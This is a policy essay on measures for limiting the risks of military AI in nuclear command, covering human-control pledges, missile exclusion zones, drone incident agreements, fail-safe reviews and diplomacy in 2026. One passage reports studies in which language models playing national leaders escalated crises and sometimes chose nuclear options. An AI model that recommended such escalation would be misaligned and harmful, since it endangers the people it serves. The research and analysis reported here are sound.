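In July 2022, as Su and colleagues recount, France, Britain and the United States committed themselves to human control over actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They did so in a paper submitted to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision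 to use nuclear weapons".

The 2022 wording is broader because it includes the information that leaders receive. A warning system that reported an attack without any human check would arguably violate it. Under the 2024 wording, software could detect the attack, identify the attacker and draft the response, as long as a person made the final decision. Su and colleagues find that no government has fully explained which actions its pledge covers.

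American law also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. A president can't repeal a statute alone, so it should reassure a rival a little more than a statement at a summit. But governments can change or ignore laws, as the article concedes, and China can't see whether an American command centre follows this one.

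The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and, in December 2025, one on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The resolutions aren't binding, but the debates have produced something close to a definition of human control. A 2024 UN report on governments' views of autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues cite, records that operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and must be able to use their judgment, limit the weapon's tasks and targets, and switch it off. These standards are for conventional weapons, and even for those Russia rejects any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement".

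Russia has made no official pledge to keep a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing the human in that decision was "currently impractical". His statement is somewhat reassuring, but the word "currently" leaves Moscow free to change its mind.

A state that never wanted an automatic launch system gives up little by pledging not to have one. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that cheating would do little harm to the other signatories, because most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice. The pledge is therefore safe to sign, but B learns little from A's signature. Horowitz adds that states unsure of their second-strike capability may refuse to sign, since they have the most use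 for automatic retaliation.

Giving up automatic retaliation could do harm if a state's leaders fear that its rival's first missiles will kill them. The CNAS paper warns that without automatic retaliation, they may feel they have to fire on an ambiguous warning instead of waiting for proof.

The pledge does little to limit the threat from A's tracker. In the earlier launcher table, having people approve each strike raises the number of weapons A needs against B's 100 launchers only from 300 to 400. If A has 400, it can fully honour its pledge and still disarm B.

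Even for automatic launch, the pledge covers very different kinds of control. An officer who doubts alarms, as Petrov did, counts as a human in the loop, and so does one who approves whatever the screen recommends. Both could be working under the same pledge, yet in the earlier example, a tenfold rise in the share of false alarms that ended in a launch raised the risk over 30 years from 3 percent to 26 percent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what human control means when leaders depend on assessments that AI produced, or have too little time to question them.

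The Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. It wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding commitment and to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could make an accident less likely, but a rival would still have to trust that it was switched on.

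Su and colleagues report a different objection from some states without nuclear weapons, whose officials worried that a promise to keep nuclear decisions in human hands might seem to legitimise those decisions. The United States left the promise out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought wider support.

A ban on certain vehicles would be easier to verify than a rule about how decisions are made. The CNAS paper suggests prohibiting uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and aircraft that can return to base. It reports no known deployments of such vehicles. A bomber without a cockpit would suggest a violation, although a cockpit wouldn't prove that a pilot is in control. The ban would exempt missiles and torpedoes, which make only one trip, so negotiators would have to decide whether Russia's Poseidon drone counts as a torpedo.

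### Keeping weapons away from launchers

In the RAND paper, Geist and Lohn proposed limits on basing strike weapons near mobile launchers. These limits directly address B's main fear, and because they give the launchers more time to move, they work without anyone inspecting software.

In the running example, A has 300 missiles ten minutes away and needs three to destroy each launcher, so B has to own 120 launchers to keep 20. If A pulls the missiles back until they are 20 minutes away, it needs at least 12 for each launcher. It can then destroy at most 25 launchers, so B needs only 45 to keep 20. This saves B the cost of 75 launchers, and A doesn't have to reveal any code.

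A limit on how close a state may deploy missiles to its rival has to be written in minutes of flight time, or in different distances for different weapons. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 300 km, while a ballistic missile can cover that distance in about four. A single 300 km zone would do a lot to protect the rival from the cruise missile but very little to protect it from the ballistic missile.

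B's satellites can watch airfields and the larger ground-based launchers. They can't find a missile submarine that has entered an exclusion zone, and they may miss a stealthy bomber, so A could comply fully on land while cheating at sea. Compliance is also easy to reverse. Under the INF Treaty, which ended in 2019, a banned missile was a violation wherever inspectors found it. A weapon just outside an exclusion zone is legal, but it could be back inside the next morning. B would therefore gain some warning of an attack but would not be permanently safe.

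A could lose a lot by accepting this limit. If it has promised to defend a country near B, the missiles that threaten B's launchers may be the ones it needs to stop B's army, so a government can refuse the limit without planning a first strike.

### Incidents involving autonomous systems

An accident can also alarm a rival. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a September warning from a group of American and Chinese specialists whose work helps inform official talks. They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked it.

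The usual model for preventing such misunderstandings is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their navies from escalating. A version for autonomous systems could include rules of behaviour, notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline. The best argument for it, from the CNAS paper, is that outsiders can observe a drone's behaviour even though they can't see its programming. If the rule is never to fire first, B can check at every encounter whether A's drones follow it. After 300 independent encounters without a breach, B could be 95 percent sure, by the 3/n rule from the last section, that A's drones break the rule less than 1 percent of the time, at least in peacetime.

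Past agreements have had modest results. Horowitz says the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly". The United States and China made agreements about military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. Rules also tend to fail when obeying them becomes too great a disadvantage. Submarines in the First World War were supposed to follow the old law on capturing merchant ships, but surfacing to do so exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare.

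Autonomy gives a state that breaks an agreement a new excuse. If A's drone rams one of B's ships, A can blame a software fault, and Horowitz notes how difficult it is to show that an accident involving software really was an accident. A hotline would let A explain quickly, but B couldn't tell from the explanation alone whether it was true.

States could also mark their drones with lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. The CNAS paper warns that if a rival trusts a marking but misunderstands it, this could be at least as dangerous as having no marking.

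An area closed to drones would do more to ease the fear of tracking, but asking for one might reveal roughly where B's submarines patrol. If they could be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres and B asks A to keep drones out of 1 million, A may conclude that it can ignore the other nine-tenths. This matters less if the submarines patrol in well-known protected waters, as Chinese and Russian ones do. Outside the closed area, a drone could still follow a submarine for weeks without breaking any rule of the road.

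### Exchanges on testing and fail-safe reviews

A could tell B how it tests military AI without revealing how well any system performs. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, promoting the practice but not publishing the reviews. B would learn whether A's official testing process is serious, but not whether a general had skipped it to save time.

Good testing also makes weapons more effective, a difficulty the CNAS paper discusses at length. If A's advice helps B's engineers find faults in their warning software, A becomes safer, because B might otherwise launch missiles at A on a false alarm. But if the same advice improves B's software for hunting A's launchers, A has made itself less safe. Limiting the exchange to false alarms would avoid much of this problem, although engineers can apply a good test method to more than one program.

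A comprehensive, independent national fail-safe review checks whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States began one in 2022. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI, because older reviews assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central. CNAS (2025) also recommended including AI in oversight of the American arsenal.

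The review's findings would be secret, so B would see little more than an announcement. But a review can reduce the danger even if it reassures nobody. If it led A to fix a fault, and the fix halved the chance that a false alarm would end in a launch, the risk of a mistaken launch would fall by about half. A can also start a review without B's agreement.

Su and colleagues suggest that states could go further and develop common methods for assessing AI risks in nuclear systems. They compare this to past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. A state can benefit when its rival's weapons are better protected against unauthorized use.

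### Chips and shared software

State A might offer to declare its data centres and let its rival, B, inspect them, since inspectors can count chips. This could ease B's fear that A is about to train a far more capable general model. It would do much less to ease B's fear of an AI tracking system, which needs few chips.

A rough calculation shows how few chips are needed to search satellite images of a whole country. China covers 9.6 million square kilometres, so a complete image at half-metre resolution has about 38 trillion pixels. Suppose the software needs 100,000 calculations per pixel, roughly what a common image-recognition network uses, and a modern AI chip does a thousand trillion calculations a second. One chip running at full speed could search the whole country in about an hour, and 100 chips could do it in under a minute. Real systems run more slowly and would examine many images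 of each place, but even 1,000 chips are hard to find among the hundreds of thousands in a large data centre, so inspectors who wanted to limit the search would do better to count satellites.

The United States has so far restricted China's access to chips through export controls instead of mutual checks. In the week of the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, it tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such controls may slow a rival, but they give it no information about American AI and no reason to feel safer.

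The RAND paper also raised the idea of sharing a decision aid with the adversary. Suppose A's leaders use software to compare their options in a crisis and give B a copy. B could enter its own possible moves and see which ones the software treats as preparation for an attack. B might learn, for example, that the software treats sending 70 launchers out of garrison as preparation but doesn't treat sending 20 that way, and so avoid frightening A by mistake.

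A hostile B could use the same copy to plan a real attack that looked harmless for as long as possible. B might also dislike what it found. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five showed some escalation, occasionally sudden, and most of them chose violent or nuclear options in rare cases. Later tests on 12 newer models had similar results. If B's copy recommended a nuclear strike in even five of 1,000 simulated crises, sharing it would have made B more afraid. Even if it never recommended one, B still wouldn't know whether A's leaders used the same version.

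### A tracker meant for a small power

Suppose A announces that its new tracking AI is aimed at a small regional power with 20 mobile launchers, and B, which has 120, doesn't believe A. As before, B can expect 20 of its launchers to survive an attack by A's 300 distant missiles. A now also plans to base 60 fast missiles near the small power, three for each of that power's launchers.

If 60 of A's missiles can reach B's launchers in three minutes, each could destroy one launcher. A could then destroy 160 launchers in all, more than B has. B would need 180 launchers for 20 to survive.

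The easiest measure for A to offer is a statement that the system is not for use against B. A could also pledge to keep the system under human control, describe how it was tested and offer an agreement on drone incidents. B would have no reason to refuse any of these measures, but they would not reduce the threat to its launchers, because A could honor them all and still destroy 120 of them.

A could offer to choose orbits that suit its stated purpose. A satellite passes directly over latitudes only as far north as its orbit is tilted. If the small power were North Korea, whose northern tip is at about 43 degrees, satellites tilted at 43 degrees would cover all of it. Allowing for cameras that look sideways, they might see up to about 48 degrees. Russia's mobile missiles are based well north of that, and Russia could confirm the orbits with its own radars. Changing them later would be expensive.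 Tilting an orbit by another 20 degrees takes a change in speed of

2 × 7.6 km/s × sin(10°) ≈ 2.6 km/s

which is far more than small satellites normally have the fuel for. The offer would do little for China, though, since most of its territory lies south of 48 degrees.

A could also limit the 60 missiles to a range that covers the small power but not B's launchers. B would then need only the 120 launchers it already has. The limit would disadvantage A, because short-range missiles have to sit closer to the small power, where they are easier to attack, and are useless elsewhere. If B's launchers operate right beside the small power, any missile that can reach one can reach the other, so A would have to offer fewer missiles instead.

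B would still have doubts, because A's older satellites pass over all of B's territory and A could retrain the software on pictures of B's launchers without anyone noticing. A could also swap the short-range missiles for longer-range ones, or give its 300 distant missiles guidance that follows a moving target. B might also ask what will happen to the tracker if the small power disarms.

A state planning a first strike on B could readily sign everything in the easy package, but it would refuse the range limit. Without those 60 missiles it can't destroy B's last 20 launchers, so accepting the limit would mean giving up the plan or at least postponing it.

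A's answer would not prove its intentions. Suppose a peaceful A would accept the range limit 60 percent of the time, because it sometimes needs the longer range to protect an ally, and an A planning to attack would accept 10 percent of the time, hoping to break the limit later. If B starts with even odds, acceptance raises the odds that A is peaceful to six to one. That is a big change, but B needed eight to one in the earlier game, in which A's AI might disarm B. If A refuses, the chance that it is peaceful falls to about 31 percent, which is worrying but leaves B far from certain that A plans to attack.

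The time A would need to undo the limit matters just as much. If bringing in longer-range missiles takes three weeks and B can see them arrive, B has time to send out its launchers and start hiding them. If it takes one night, B should plan as if the missiles were already there.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have discussed the easy package far more than limits on forces. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. President Trump says he wants a modernised deal that includes China, but AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits, with over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In May, the NPT Review Conference, which meets every five years, ended without consensus even though, according to Perry World House, its chair had cut the draft down to the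 treaty's most basic principles.

The United States and China have made more progress on AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Lonergan reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and that China affirmed in its account of the meeting that AI must stay under human control. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes verification or enforcement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

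Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 pledge because it includes conventional war. It is also vaguer, since nobody has said what counts as a major operation or as human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

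On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way summit of their countries' leaders and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Trump credited it to a "historic summit", according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). A dialogue with no date or agenda would not justify B's planners cancelling a single launcher, but it would bring China into discussions of nuclear risk, which it has usually avoided.

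In November 2026, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project to identify measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing, Washington and the other nuclear powers might accept. The centre proposes to use the interest in managing AI to revive cooperation on nuclear risk, instead of trying to rebuild Cold War arms control for three large powers.

It also answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for diplomacy. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. And because much military AI has commercial origins, some standards and testing methods are already public, and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The first argument is convincing for new command systems, which take years to build and introduce,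 but weaker for a tracker already in service, which A could update without changing how its officers work.

### The case for and against

Supporters mostly make modest claims for these measures. Horowitz argues that even competitors share an interest in keeping an accident from starting a war. Lonergan points out that the American and Chinese arrangements would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power, which makes them easier to accept. Unofficial talks between experts are not binding, but the CNAS paper notes that some experts may later enter government and take what they learned with them.

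Some critics think the results are empty. Su and colleagues cite experts who call commitments to human control "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told AP before the Shenzhen talks that the world needed more than "diplomatic theater and photo opportunities". He didn't oppose meeting, but thought the summit could at best begin a process that would eventually lead to sustained negotiations.

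Others see a risk in trusting a measure too much. A state that holds back on military AI because it believes a rival is following the same code of conduct will be exposed if the rival cheats. The CNAS paper says this may be a particular worry for democracies because, it argues, they are more likely to keep the agreements they sign. It therefore predicts that states will prefer informal codes that don't require them to give anything up.

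The danger of trusting a rival's promise depends on what a state does in return. B can welcome a hotline, a pledge and a fail-safe review without changing its forces, so it loses almost nothing if A is lying. B should be much more careful about cutting its force from 180 launchers to 120 in exchange for a range limit. It could keep the crews trained and the production line open until it had watched A's bases by satellite for a few years, though A would also see the open production line.
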